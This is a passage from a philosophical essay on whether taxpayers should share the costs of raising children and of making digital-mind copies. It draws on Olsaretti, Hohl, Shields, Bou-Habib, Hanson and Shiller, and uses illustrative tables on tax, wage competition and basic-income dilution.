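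Barney could still gain overall. Pebbles pays her taxes while he is retired and draws her own pension after he has died. Without her generation, he would have paid for his elders' pensions and received none himself. Hohl accepts that non-parents benefit from the next generation in this way. But they would benefit under any pension system, since even private savings are of little use if nobody is working. So the benefit doesn't depend on the government's decision to give everyone a pension, and Olsaretti can't use it to show that this decision puts non-parents in debt. It better supports treating children as public goods in the older sense.

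Olsaretti's rejoinder, *Why Socializing the Costs of Children Is Fair to Parents* (2022), starts from the fact that welfare states already spread both kinds of cost. They pay for some of the care of children and fund those children's later health care and pensions from taxes that are no higher for parents than for non-parents. Non-parents therefore help pay for Pebbles's pension as well as benefiting from her taxes, and a fair account has to include both.

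Hohl also objects that Olsaretti's version of fair play covers far too much. It gives a claim to anyone required to bear costs to benefit others. But taxpayers must bear costs to support the poor, and it would be absurd for them to demand compensation from the poor.

Hohl considers two ways to narrow the principle. One is that producers own what they produce, as someone who discovers a drug might claim the right to set its price. But then Pebbles, rather than her parents, would seem to own her earnings. The other is that parents deserve something for work that benefits everyone. Hohl replies that this brings back the original fair play principle, which the new argument was supposed to improve on. She adds that a common scheme doesn't have to reward contributions, since its members might decide to share according to need.

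A government owes conscripted soldiers pay because it orders them to do a particular job and stops them from earning money elsewhere, but nobody ordered Fred and Wilma to have a child. Hohl's objections still allow helping poor parents, and paying people to have children if too few are born, but neither policy depends on others owing parents for the benefits their children bring.

### Egalitarian productive fairness

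Olsaretti has since stopped relying on fair play. She now thinks the principle explains why people should comply with just institutions, but not what just institutions would be like. Her new argument, which she calls egalitarian productive fairness, uses Dworkin's auction, which Casal and Williams also used in arguing against parents.

Prices in the auction reflect what others give up, so it matters what a buyer will do with a resource. Dworkin imagines that Adrian wants a piece of land to grow tomatoes, which other people want to eat, while Bruce wants the same land for a private tennis court. Suppose the land is worth 10 units to everyone else and the tomatoes would be worth 7. If Bruce takes the land, the others lose 10. If Adrian takes it and they get the tomatoes, they lose only 3. It would be unfair to charge Adrian as though others lost as much from his plans as from Bruce's.

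A market can solve the problem for tomatoes, because Adrian can sell them and get his money back. But Fred and Wilma can't sell Pebbles or her future taxes. Olsaretti thinks they are overcharged if they have to pay the full market price for everything she needs, with no credit for what she will contribute. Having a child may look like an expensive taste only because the price doesn't account for the benefits to others.

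The government could correct the price by letting parents keep most of the taxes their children pay, or by sharing both the costs and the benefits among everyone. Productive fairness allows either. Olsaretti prefers sharing because of the idea of a shared fate, which also led her to reject Parental Provision.

Her argument also addresses the point that parents would have children anyway, as an example of two tomato growers shows. One refuses to plant anything unless he gets paid. The other grows tomatoes for a local charity, and his neighbours help themselves to the spare ones because a fence would be expensive. Both use the same land and produce the same tomatoes. If only the first can claim anything from the neighbours, the second does worse just because he didn't hold out for money. A critic could reply that the generous grower already gets what he wants. But Dworkin's theory equalises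 resources, not satisfaction, and we don't usually pay people less because they enjoy their jobs.

This version handles taxes that help the poor better than the socialised goods argument does. It compares people who differ only in what they want to do with their resources. A surgeon who earns a fortune partly because of unusual inborn talent has also been lucky, and taxing her to help the unlucky is part of the same ideal of equality. But Olsaretti assumes that children bring a net benefit to others, at least up to a certain number. If Hohl is right that a typical child adds nothing on balance, parents have no net benefit to claim credit for.

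Alexander Forbes (2026), a philosopher at Monash University, draws a different conclusion from Dworkin's theory. In a conference talk in July, he argued that if parents are responsible for the costs of their choices, they should also receive the benefits. The main benefit is demographic renewal, the replacement of people who retire and die. Forbes thinks the state should pay parents what this renewal would fetch in a hypothetical market, and that it could discover the price by aiming for a particular birth rate. Presumably it would adjust the payment until the birth rate reached that target. He would share the actual costs of children only among parents.

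The market price of a child could differ greatly from the cost of raising one. If people wanted enough children to meet the country's target without payment, the price would be zero. Olsaretti's generous tomato grower would then get nothing, though in her view he would still have a claim.

### Do copies meet the conditions?

None of these philosophers discusses copies, but we can test copies against the same conditions.

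A copy might be worth more to the public than a child. The lawyer's copy can start work and pay taxes on its first day. Hohl's point about pensions is also much weaker for copies, because a mind that doesn't age may never need to retire. It could pay into the pension system for a century and take nothing out. But if its wages fall to the cost of running it, there will be nothing left to tax. And an ageing country clearly needs some new workers, but not a millionth copy of the same lawyer. How much the public should pay depends partly on whether it could get the same benefits more cheaply, for example from immigration.

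Making a copy is a small burden compared with raising a child, but the principle of fair play can apply to small burdens too. If the maker earns the money back within a month, though, no burden remains for others to share.

If Betty hires a copy to write her will, she has clearly accepted a benefit, but she has also paid for it, so she doesn't owe the maker a second payment for the copy's electricity. Fair play can create a debt only for benefits that reach her in other ways, such as through taxes or through a discovery that the copy publishes for everyone to use. If competition from copies makes wills cheaper, Betty gains and human lawyers lose, but whether effects on prices should count is a separate question.

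A firm that makes copies for profit isn't trying to help Barney any more than Fred and Wilma were. Anyone who thinks parents can't ask others to share their costs because their motives were private should say the same about the firm. Some makers would intend to help others. An uploaded doctor might copy herself because her town has no other doctor. And if a government ordered a firm to run a thousand copies of a doctor during an epidemic, it would owe the firm payment for the same reason that it owes soldiers their pay.

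A tax system could connect makers and third parties in a common scheme, as it connects parents and non-parents. Whether third parties must share the cost of a copy would then depend heavily on what the system does with the money the copy earns.

### Who gets what the copy earns?

Suppose running a copy costs 30 units a year. The table uses invented numbers to compare three copies. A firm owns the first and keeps everything the copy earns. The second is free, keeps its own wages and pays tax on them. The third spends its time on private hobbies and produces nothing for anyone else. It may well be wrong for a firm to own a mind with rights, but the law might still allow it.

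| Units per year | Copy owned by a firm | Free copy | Copy that produces nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Running cost | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tax | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Left for the firm | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for the copy | 0 | 50 | −30 |

The firm has the weakest case for sharing costs. It resembles the tomato grower who sells his whole crop, because its customers have already paid for what they received. If the public also paid the copy's running cost, the firm would keep 100 units instead of 70, and Barney and Betty would get nothing in return. Refusing to pay therefore doesn't make them free-riders, and if they did pay, the firm would, if anything, be free-riding on them.

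The maker of the free copy is in almost the same position as Fred and Wilma. Suppose she spent 60 units on hardware and on supporting the copy until it found work. She gets none of its wages, while the public gets 20 units a year, or a little less if the copy uses public services. If the fair play principle is sound, or if Olsaretti is right about productive fairness, the public should bear some of the 60, even though the maker would have paid it all herself because she wanted a descendant. But the argument supports sharing only what she spent, since the copy pays its own running cost of 30 from its wages.

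The third copy gives Barney and Betty no benefit that could oblige them to share its cost. It still has a claim to subsistence, regardless of what it earns, but its maker can't appeal to fair play to make others pay for it.

Many parents also raise a child who never works or pays tax, and it would be cruel to stop supporting those parents for that reason. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti avoid this conclusion by assuming that parents produce the benefit collectively. Elford suggests instead that the principle of stakes, the rule for which costs come with a choice, could depend on the kind of choice. Fighting fires is characteristically useful to the community, so a firefighter injured at a fire shouldn't bear the cost of the injury, even if the building burned down anyway. Having children might also be characteristically useful, even if a particular child turns out not to benefit others.

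This generosity is harder to extend to makers. When Fred and Wilma have Pebbles, they can't know what work she will do or whether she will be able to work at all. Someone who copies an adult mind has much better evidence. If the original has spent thirty years on private hobbies and intends to carry on, the copy probably will too, and makers of useful copies could reasonably object to being pooled with whoever made it. A maker who copies a hard-working mind, only for the copy to fail through bad luck, has a fairer claim to be included.

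### How tax law can change the answer

Even if the firm's copy and the free copy do exactly the same work, the public owes something for only one of them because the money goes to different places. A legislature can change where the money goes without changing the copies.

Suppose the government starts to tax the firm's profit at 50 percent. The firm earns 100, deducts the running cost of 30, and pays half of the remaining 70, which is 35. The firm might then use the socialised goods argument to say that the public should pay a share of the copy's costs because it takes a share of the copy's earnings.

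The public already shares the cost through the tax system. If a copy earns Y and costs m to run, a tax on profit at rate t raises t(Y − m) = tY − tm. The public takes a fraction t of the earnings and, because the firm can deduct its costs, also pays a fraction t of the running cost. In the example, the government would have collected 50 without the deduction, so the deduction is worth 15 to the firm, half of the 30 it spends on running the copy. The firm would have a stronger complaint if the government taxed its earnings at 50 percent and allowed no deduction, because the government would then take half of what the copy earned and pay none of its running cost.

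Fred and Wilma have no such deduction. Pebbles pays tax on her wages, and what her parents spent on her doesn't reduce that tax. Public schools and child benefits play roughly the same role as the firm's deduction, because they make the public pay part of the cost of producing a taxpayer. This is perhaps the best argument for Society Pays, and it also explains why makers who already have a tax deduction can't use the same argument to ask for a subsidy as well.

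A legislature could also remove most of the maker's claim by exempting digital minds from income tax, because the free copy's wages would then no longer benefit the public. Some benefits would remain. For example, a copy that invented a vaccine and gave away the recipe would still help everyone.

A government can create or cancel a debt of fairness by changing a tax rate. This may seem odd, but it fits Hodgson's case for starting from institutions. Fairness may require anyone who takes a share of a copy's earnings to take a share of its costs too, but that requirement doesn't determine how large the share of the earnings should be. It could be zero, with makers keeping all the earnings and paying all the costs, or it could be very large. To choose between these arrangements, we need some further view of what a just society would look like.

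Even so, this modest requirement rules out an arrangement that firms may well want, in which they keep a copy's profits and the public covers its losses. Suppose a firm keeps all the earnings of its copy for ten years and pays no tax on them. Then wages fall, and the copy earns only 20 a year while still costing 30 to run. If the firm asks the public to cover the missing 10, Barney and Betty can point out that they received none of the earlier profit. If the public had taken half the profit all along, the firm could fairly ask it to cover half the loss, or 5 a year.

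## How much would others have to pay?

Even if the fair play argument succeeds and Barney and Betty must help pay for Pebbles, they can still ask how much. Shields thinks most theories of justice assume what he calls the Standard View, that parents and non-parents should share equally the costs of everything children have a right to. Fred and Wilma would pay for luxuries like organic cotton clothes themselves, but everyone would contribute equally to Pebbles's food, care and schooling.

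According to figures that Shields cites, schools alone cost the public $16,390 a year per pupil in the United States and £7,460 in the United Kingdom. A just society might owe children more than existing societies provide. Shields accepts, for the sake of argument, that people who benefit from children owe parents something, but he thinks fair play supports a much smaller debt than the Standard View assumes.

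### What can parents put on the bill?

Shields separates the total bill from each person's share of it. Friends at a restaurant might agree to split the bill equally and still disagree about whether one friend's taxi fare belongs on it. He gives four conditions for a cost to belong on the bill for a public good:

- Somebody must have a moral duty to meet it.
- The producer must actually incur it. If a wizard makes a bridge by casting a spell, the people who cross it don't owe him a share of what builders would have charged.
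- It must come from producing the good, and not from the producer's other projects.
- It must be what the good costs without violating anyone's rights. The people who cross a bridge can't refuse to pay for the steel because the builder could have stolen it.

Together, these conditions give what he calls the Costs Claim, the principle that people who benefit from a public good must pay a fair share of the morally required costs its producers incur in making it without violating anyone's rights.

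The Costs Claim is ambiguous about which entitlements count. The Standard View counts whatever the child is entitled to. Shields instead counts the entitlements that people have to create to produce the public good without violating rights. His example is pain relief in childbirth. The child, Pebbles, has no right to be born to a mother who receives pain relief, but denying it to her mother, Wilma, would violate Wilma's rights, so its cost counts. The cost of fertility treatment counts only if a society would otherwise have too few children. If there are already plenty, fair play gives the public no reason to fund the treatment, though there might be other good reasons to do so.

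The Costs Claim is also ambiguous about how much of the good others have to pay for. They might owe a share of the cost of however many children parents have. Shields objects that parents could then decide on their own how much everyone else owes. He accepts that people can owe something for a benefit they never asked for, but he doesn't think those who produce the benefit should be free to increase the debt.

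Shields concludes that non-parents must share only the necessary costs of the cheapest public good that people could produce without violating rights, even if a larger good would be better value. Suppose 6 units of benefit cost 4 units of money, and 10 units of benefit cost 5. The larger good is cheaper per unit, but Barney might have a better use for the extra unit of money. Shields adds that the good must be substantial, so Barney presumably can't say that a single child in the whole country would have been enough. But Shields doesn't say how much counts as substantial, and how much non-parents owe depends heavily on this.

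In an example with invented numbers, Fred and Wilma spend 100 units on what Pebbles is entitled to, but people could have produced the same public benefit for 60. The two couples equally split the costs that should be shared.

| Units | Standard View | Necessary costs only |
|---|---|---|
| Parents spend | 100 | 100 |
| Open to sharing | 100 | 60 |
| Barney and Betty pay | 50 | 30 |
| Fred and Wilma pay | 50 | 70 |

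Fred and Wilma pay half of the 60, because they benefit from the next generation too, and all of the remaining 40. More generally, if parents spend C, the cheapest permissible method costs M, and the fair share of non-parents is a fraction f, then non-parents owe f × min(C, M). The formula takes the smaller amount because parents can't charge others for money they didn't spend.

On Shields's account, non-parents also owe nothing toward the costs of children who never add to the public benefit. He admits this may seem cruel, and is inclined to think the public goods approach really is unfair and cruel in some ways. One partial remedy would be to divide the money from non-parents equally among all parents, whatever their children contribute.

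### Could migrants provide the same benefit for less?

Countries can also get new workers through immigration. The UK government's *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration* explains that migrants who arrive in their 20s and 30s are more likely to pay in more than they take out, partly because the state has not paid for their childhood. The *FRS migration supplementary forecast information release* (2025) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts Britain's public finances, assumes that a representative migrant arrives at 25 and so counts no public spending on their education.

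Somebody else has paid for the migrants' education. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti are broadly sympathetic to the view that the receiving country should compensate the migrants' parents or home country. Even with compensation, they expect migration to be cheaper than raising children locally, at least when the migrants come from much poorer countries. If it is cheaper, do taxpayers still have to share the costs of local children?

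They answer that it depends on the reason for sharing the costs. If the aim is to persuade people to have more children, migration undermines the case, because the country can fill its jobs without a higher birth rate. If the aim is to help the children people will have anyway become productive and law-abiding, the case still holds, since those children still need good schools. It is harder to say whether fairness still requires taxpayers to share parents' costs.

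Fairness requires people to pay only for benefits that are worth their cost, and Bou-Habib and Olsaretti ask what we should compare those benefits with. In their example, about 254,000 children were born in Australia in 1996, and the country admitted about 125,000 skilled immigrants in 2014, when those children turned 18. Suppose this total of 379,000 people was ideal, but Australia could have admitted another 100,000 migrants for less than it cost to support 100,000 of the children. Compared with the best available arrangement, taxpayers owed support for only 154,000 children. Compared with having no local children at all, they owed support for all 254,000, and would have owed it for many more had they been born.

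Bou-Habib and Olsaretti reject both comparisons as one-sided. Suppose workers can produce a public good more cheaply at night, but they work during the day so that they can see their families. Comparing their work with night work would make them bear the whole extra cost of working during the day. Comparing it with no production at all would be too generous, because the workers could drive to work even if public transport were convenient and cheaper, and charge everyone else for the difference.

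They propose a compromise in which others must share the costs if they are better off than they would be without the good, and if the producers have kept as close to the best arrangement as they can without giving up a *compelling interest*. A compelling interest is one that matters to everyone, whatever their plans in life, such as freedom of conscience or choice of occupation. They think the choice of whether to have a child is another. If this interest protects families as large as those Australians had in 1996, taxpayers owed support for all 254,000 children, even though migrants would have been cheaper.

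This protection has limits. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti think that, because of climate change, the duty to share the costs of children probably ends after the first child in wealthy countries. They also suggest that a tiny state like San Marino might be able to get all its workers from abroad. Non-parents there might gain nothing from local children, in which case parents seeking help with the costs would have to appeal to their own interest in having a family rather than to fairness.

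Shields replies that if workers have a right not to work at night, the cost of daytime work is necessary and he already counts it. If they have no such right, or would give it up for overtime pay, he doesn't see why the public should pay more. He also thinks that an interest in choosing the size of your family protects you from a law against having a second child, but doesn't entitle you to have others share the cost. This seems right for a fifth child but less convincing for a first, since people who can't afford any children don't have much choice.

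### Are copies like migrants?

A copy, like a migrant, arrives as an adult. Somebody paid for the lawyer's childhood, but the same childhood serves any number of copies. If an upbringing costs $500,000 and the lawyer has a thousand copies, fully compensating whoever paid for it would cost only $500 per copy.

The maker can't charge the public what it would have cost to raise and train another human lawyer. Under the Costs Claim, the maker, like the wizard, can ask others to share only the actual costs.

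Cheap copies could also reduce what *parents* can claim. If a copy could provide the same public benefit as Pebbles for 10 units, then under Shields's argument only 10 of the 100 units that Fred and Wilma spend would be open to sharing. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti's compromise would protect parents for a while, but only if non-parents are better off with local children than without them. They think most countries meet this condition because there aren't enough suitable migrants in the world to replace local children entirely. Copies could remove that limit, given enough hardware. A large country that could get all its workers by copying would be in San Marino's position, and parents there would need a different argument for public support.

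Bou-Habib and Olsaretti discuss weapons factories that produce more than a country needs. Nobody has a compelling interest in choosing how many weapons to make, so taxpayers don't have to pay for the surplus. The same seems true of a firm that makes copies to sell the copies' work. An upload who wants a single descendant has a better claim to the protection Bou-Habib and Olsaretti give parents, although she too would have to show that other people benefit.

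Workers in a weapons factory have compelling interests, such as time off, and the public can't demand cheaper weapons at the expense of those interests. Copies that work for the public are workers too. It might be cheaper to run them without rest and delete them when the job is finished, but if this would violate their rights, the public can't use the lower cost to reduce its share.

### What if a thousand copies do no more good than a hundred?

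Suppose each copy costs 30 units a year to run, and the public gets a benefit worth 12,000 units from the first hundred copies and nothing from any others. If a firm makes a thousand copies, they cost 30,000 units a year, but others could be asked to share only the 3,000 units for the first hundred, because the rest add no public benefit.

If we compared the result with having no copies, the public could owe the full cost of up to 400 copies, since 400 × 30 = 12,000. It would then be paying for 300 copies that gave it no benefit, which is a strong reason to reject that comparison.

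Shields's limit might be lower than a hundred. If twenty copies would already provide a substantial benefit, the public would have to share the cost of only those twenty, even if each of the other eighty was worth four times its cost. This limit seems harsh on parents, because a society that later finds it wanted more thirty-year-olds can't go back and have more children. It is more reasonable for copies, because a public that wants eighty more can agree on a price with the maker and have them running soon afterwards.

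If there are too many copies, someone also has to decide which makers get the public's money. Suppose ten firms have ten copies each, and the public pays 3,000 units to cover them all. One firm then makes another 900 useless copies. If the public still divides the 3,000 units equally among all copies, that firm has 910 of the 1,000 copies and receives 2,730 units, while each other firm's payment falls from 300 units to 30. Dividing the money equally among makers would remove the incentive to make useless copies, unless a firm could split itself into many smaller ones.

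Experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that the benefit of adding another agent falls as the team grows. These agents may or may not count as digital minds, but they show what can happen when many instances of the same model work on one problem. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 33.89 percent of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.94 percent, and 1,024 agents reached 55.06 percent. Going from one agent to 128 added about 0.13 percentage points per extra agent, compared with about 0.005 from 128 to 1,024.

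Agents that work separately may reach this point sooner. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 separate agents achieved 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 did, though agents organised into teams kept improving for longer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, which also found diminishing returns as teams grew from one agent to 100.

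The benefit of each extra copy doesn't always fall from the start. Across five tasks in *Agensh*, the average score rose by 1.37 points between one agent and eight, but by 5.84 points between eight and 32. Public benefit can also differ from test scores. A thousand copies of a doctor could treat patients in a thousand different villages, and the last might do as much good as the first. So it would make little sense to set a fixed limit on how many copies can have their costs shared without knowing what the copies do.

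Hodgson gives another reason to limit payments. He thinks Canada and the United States pay doctors much more than is necessary to attract the best people, which takes money away from other important needs. Any citizen, including a doctor, can object to this, and he thinks the same would be true if a society made conditions for parents much better than necessary. A subsidy for copies would be similarly wasteful if firms would make all the useful ones without public money. But Hodgson also warns that societies are tempted to exploit people who will have children however bad the conditions are. An upload who badly wants a descendant could be exploited in a similar way.

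### What if ordinary software could do the work?

A program with no moral status may be able to do a copy's work more cheaply. Suppose the lawyer's copy answers legal questions for the public at a running cost of 30 units a year, and such a program could answer them equally well for 5. People could then provide the same public benefit without creating anyone who has a right to subsistence.

Under Shields's argument, the copy's entitlements would no longer be necessary costs, so the public would owe nothing on account of the copy's rights. The maker could still ask for a share of up to 5 units, which is what the work would have cost anyway. If the public already had the program and the copy added nothing to it, the maker couldn't ask for that share either.

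Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, mention substitutes of this kind as a way to prevent suffering. They say that people should not create suffering digital minds for entertainment, and suggest that systems which imitate suffering without being conscious could be acceptable substitutes. They don't discuss whether a substitute would reduce what other people owe for a mind that already exists.

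The argument from substitutes works only if the cheaper program has no moral status, and a low electricity bill doesn't prove that. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree. If the program turned out to be a digital mind too, it would have claims of its own, and the public would have to count the cost of meeting them.

It also matters when the substitute becomes available. Suppose that during an epidemic a city needs a thousand copies of a doctor because no other system can do the work, and a year later a company releases a mindless program that can. The city should probably keep paying its share of the copies' upkeep if they can't support themselves, because Shields's test is whether it was necessary to *create* the entitlements, and it was. Similarly, a country that replaces its soldiers with drones still owes the soldiers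 their pensions. The city would owe nothing, though, for copies that someone made after the program came out.

### Does a cheaper substitute reduce the copy's own claim?

It may seem insulting to tell a person that her living costs were unnecessary because a program could have done her job. A being's rights don't depend on how cheaply someone could have replaced it. If a migrant could do Pebbles's future job for less, nobody would conclude that Pebbles should get less food.

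Shields can agree, because his argument limits what non-parents owe parents under fair play and doesn't change what children are entitled to. Shulman and Bostrom defend a principle that supports the same view: if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, they don't differ in moral status just because they came into existence differently. A copy that someone made needlessly therefore has the same moral status as an otherwise identical copy that the public asked for.

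Suppose both copies need 30 units a year and can't earn anything, and the public's fair share of any necessary cost is half. The public owes 15 units for the copy it asked for, and the maker owes the other 15. A program could have done the needless copy's work for 5 units, so the public owes half of that, 2.5, and the maker owes the remaining 27.5. Each copy can still claim the full 30 units.

The fact that 5 units would have been enough to get the work done is a reason for the public to pay less, but it doesn't excuse the maker of the needless copy. The copy needs 30 units to live, and the maker, not the copy, chose to use a person where a program would have done. The limit on fair play also leaves room for a public duty to step in if the maker can't pay, like the one that Bou-Habib and Olsaretti say all sides accept for children's basic needs.

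## Do lower wages and smaller shares count as costs?

Even if the lawyer pays for her copy's hardware and electricity herself, her neighbours may end up worse off. The copy will look for work, which may lower what other lawyers can charge. It may also claim a share of whatever the society divides among its members, for example through a basic income.

Lower wages and smaller shares are quite different cases. Both might seem to be costs the maker should pay, because both fall on third parties when somebody makes a new person.

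### How copying lowers wages

In Hanson's example, the lawyer will make a copy only if its wages, plus the interest on any savings she gives it, would cover a minimum standard of living and the repayments on any loan it starts with. She might enjoy its company, but it would also compete with her for work. These considerations set the lowest wage at which she would make a copy.

Suppose lawyers earn 100 units a year and her lowest wage is 40. Copying then goes like this:

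1. She makes a copy, and the extra supply of legal work lowers the wage slightly.
2. The wage is still above 40, so she makes another copy, or the first copy does, since it thinks as she does.
3. They continue until the wage reaches 40.
4. A different lawyer, who would make copies at 30, carries on until the wage reaches 30.

Human lawyers who can't live on 30 leave the profession, even though it has more members than ever. Hanson expects a large fraction of those members to be copies of one person. This can happen even if only a few uploads are willing to copy themselves, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

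Other trades would follow, because an upload will learn a new trade if the pay covers the cost of learning it. Hanson thinks janitors would be safe from this competition for longer than programmers, since the first uploads would lack good bodies. He also expects lenders to look for capable people who will accept very low pay, because such people are the most likely to repay their loans. The lowest acceptable wage could therefore keep falling.

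### Do makers harm other workers?

Hanson argued in 1994 that this outcome would not be bad for the uploads with the most copies, since they chose it. Hal Finney (2000) objected, in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Upload Economics*, that each upload's decision to copy itself lowers the others' wages. Every upload might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand dollars each, yet each might still choose to make one or two more.

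Finney's two outcomes have the same total income, a billion dollars. Suppose the total stays fixed and one of the original thousand uploads makes a copy. Each of the 1,001 then earns about $999,000. The upload and its copy together earn nearly twice what the upload earned alone, while the other 999 lose about $999 each. Their combined loss, about $998,000, equals the pair's gain. Every upload has the same reason to copy, but if they all keep copying, they all become poor. So Finney seems right that an upload's choice to copy doesn't show that it prefers the result of everybody copying.

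Hanson's article contains a partial remedy. To keep its prices up, a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, but this works only if other families don't undercut it.

Hanson (2000) replied to Finney that the effect on wages is a pecuniary externality, meaning that it works only through prices, and that in a competitive market the change is still a net benefit. Suppose a human lawyer writes ten wills a month at 100 units each. A copy opens an office nearby, the price falls to 60, and clients now buy sixteen wills. The human lawyer still writes ten, so she loses 400 units and her clients save 400. If the six extra wills are worth 80 each to clients on average, clients gain another 120. They could pay the lawyer her full 400 and still be 120 better off, and the copy presumably gains too.

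By contrast, if smoke from the copy's power station ruined the lawyer's office, nobody would gain what she lost. Finney's million uploads may be poor, but they could do up to a thousand times as much legal work as the original thousand for the same billion dollars, so their clients would gain a great deal.

Hanson added that people who argue against having more children mainly rely on ethical rules such as maximising average wealth, no matter how few people that leaves. But Finney's objection rests only on the claim that existing uploads would all be better off if none of them made copies, which doesn't require such a rule.

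The comparison with children suggests that the maker doesn't owe the other lawyers their lost income. If Pebbles becomes a dentist and fees fall, the other dentists can't charge her parents, Fred and Wilma, for the loss, because patients were always free to go elsewhere. If they could, anyone who retrained as a dentist would owe them money too.

In a passage from *On Liberty* that Olsaretti quotes, John Stuart Mill says that having more than a very small number of children in an overpopulated country is a serious offence against everyone who lives by their labour, because it lowers wages. His argument is most persuasive when workers own nothing but their labour. But even then, employers and customers gain the money that workers lose, so it makes more sense to ask them to help the workers than to ask the parents.

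If makers don't have to pay for lost wages, they can't take credit for the matching savings either. In the example, the copy makes wills cheaper and clients gain 520 units, but 400 of those came from the human lawyer. A maker who asks the public to share the copy's costs because wills are cheaper can therefore cite a gain of at most 120 units.

### Is it enough that the winners could pay the losers?

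Robert Bradbury (2000), another member of the list, pointed out that people don't currently expect to compete with their own children. Someone who expected copying to push them out of work would want a good return before agreeing to it. In a further message two days after his first, Hanson (2000) answered in five steps:

1. Competition generally makes some groups lose.
2. In the simplest standard models, the winners gain more than the losers lose, and these models seem appropriate for copying.
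3. So if we knew how much each person had gained or lost, we could arrange transfers that left everybody better off.
4. Typically nobody arranges them, though taxes and court settlements sometimes do.
5. Even without transfers, people could protect themselves by owning a sufficiently varied mix of assets.

The fourth step is a major concession, because the lawyer doesn't benefit from the 400 units that her clients could have given her but didn't. Hanson's argument shows that a society that allows copying can afford to compensate her, but it doesn't show that she has no grounds for complaint if she gets nothing.

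The fifth step works only for people with something to invest. Suppose human wages total 60 units a year and income from property totals 40. After copying, human wages fall to 10 and income from property rises to 150. Someone who receives half of each goes from 50 to 80. If one person earns all the wages and another owns all the property, the worker drops from 60 to 10 while the owner rises from 40 to 150. Hanson suggests that workers could trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to do so early, because buyers who expect wages to collapse won't pay much for them. He also admits that people may fail to spread their risks and later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

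A tax on copies could fund compensation, but Hanson notes in a footnote to the 1994 article that it would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if we count each copy as a person. It is hard to see why a copy living on bare subsistence should pay to maintain a human lawyer's old income. The clients, lenders and owners who gained from cheap labour are better placed to pay.

Finney also asked whether copying would still make everyone rich if uploads' welfare counted equally and they shared in the redistribution, or whether the riches came from transferring value from copies to humans. Hanson answered that some redistribution would leave every creature better off, uploads included. This may be true, but it guarantees the copies very little. They wouldn't exist without copying, so if any life worth living is better than none, a copy with barely enough to live on already counts as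 better off.

### What happens when copies draw on a common fund?

Losing part of a fair share is different from losing customers. The lawyer's clients never owed her 100 units per will, but if justice entitles her to a basic income, other people owe her that income. She can object when it shrinks, even if somebody else gains exactly what she loses.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that fast-multiplying digital minds could exhaust a basic income, but they give no figures. Suppose a fund divides 1,000,000 units a year equally among 100 humans. Each receives 10,000 and needs 5,000 to live. Then someone starts one copy, which needs only 100, and the number of copies keeps doubling. Each copy gets the same share as a human.

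| Doublings | Copies | Payment to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,901 |
| 6 | 64 | 6,098 |
| 7 | 128 | 4,386 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 890 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 61 |

The payment falls below what a human needs once there are more than 100 copies, which happens at the seventh doubling. By the fourteenth, it no longer covers even a copy's needs. A human population of 100 growing by 1 percent a year would take about seventy years to add another 100 people, while copies that doubled every day would pass 100 in a week.

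The government could pay people according to need instead. The humans would take 500,000 units, leaving enough for 5,000 copies at 100 units each. But the copies would exceed that number at the thirteenth doubling, so paying by need would delay the shortage by only six doublings.

These figures are for copies that add nothing to the fund. If each copy pays 2,000 units a year in tax, the equal payment stays above 5,000 until there are 167 copies rather than 101, which delays the shortage by just one doubling. To keep the humans above their minimum however many copies there were, each copy would have to pay at least 5,000.

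A fall in wages can make a shared income much harder to sustain, even if makers should not be charged for it. If makers keep copying until pay falls to the lowest wage a copy will accept, each copy brings in less tax while the number of claimants grows. Human workers who lose their jobs also pay less tax and depend more on the shared income.

Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this outcome would require either favouring humans over minds with at least equal moral status or limiting how fast digital minds can reproduce, or some of both. They note that such limits would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans.

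### How many claimants might there be?

Whether a common fund is in danger depends on how many digital minds there will be, which nobody knows. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller (2026) of the research organisation Rethink Priorities uses two methods. In one, he estimates how many people would want digital minds for various uses, such as virtual friends and office workers. In the other, he projects the supply of AI chips and assumes that a small fraction of them will run digital minds. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but his 95 percent confidence interval spans several orders of magnitude.

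Suppose about eight billion humans share a fixed stock equally with digital minds that add nothing to it. Most of Shiller's range, from millions to tens of billions, fits in this table:

| Digital minds | Fall in each human's share |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 1% |
| 1 billion | 11% |
| 10 billion | 56% |

At the low end hardly anyone would notice. At the high end, people would lose more than half of their share.

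The number of minds with a claim could be much smaller than Shiller's totals. He counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they are conscious. He also counts by role, so one model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. He assumes a virtual friend would run for about six hours a week. If each had a claim to run all the time, the total bill would be 28 times as large as if each had a claim only to its six hours.

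In Shiller's median forecast, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries and video game characters, so many of them wouldn't compete with humans for jobs. Digital office workers matter more in unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of minds. Shiller assumes that people will build digital minds to meet human needs, and he expects demand to limit their number more than a shortage of chips does. Minds that copied themselves because they wanted descendants could multiply well beyond that demand.

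*Futures with Digital Minds*, the survey of 67 experts, asked how long it would take, after the creation of the first digital mind, for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare (capacity to benefit or suffer harm) as a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Participants had to assume that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040, although their median probability for this was only 40 percent.

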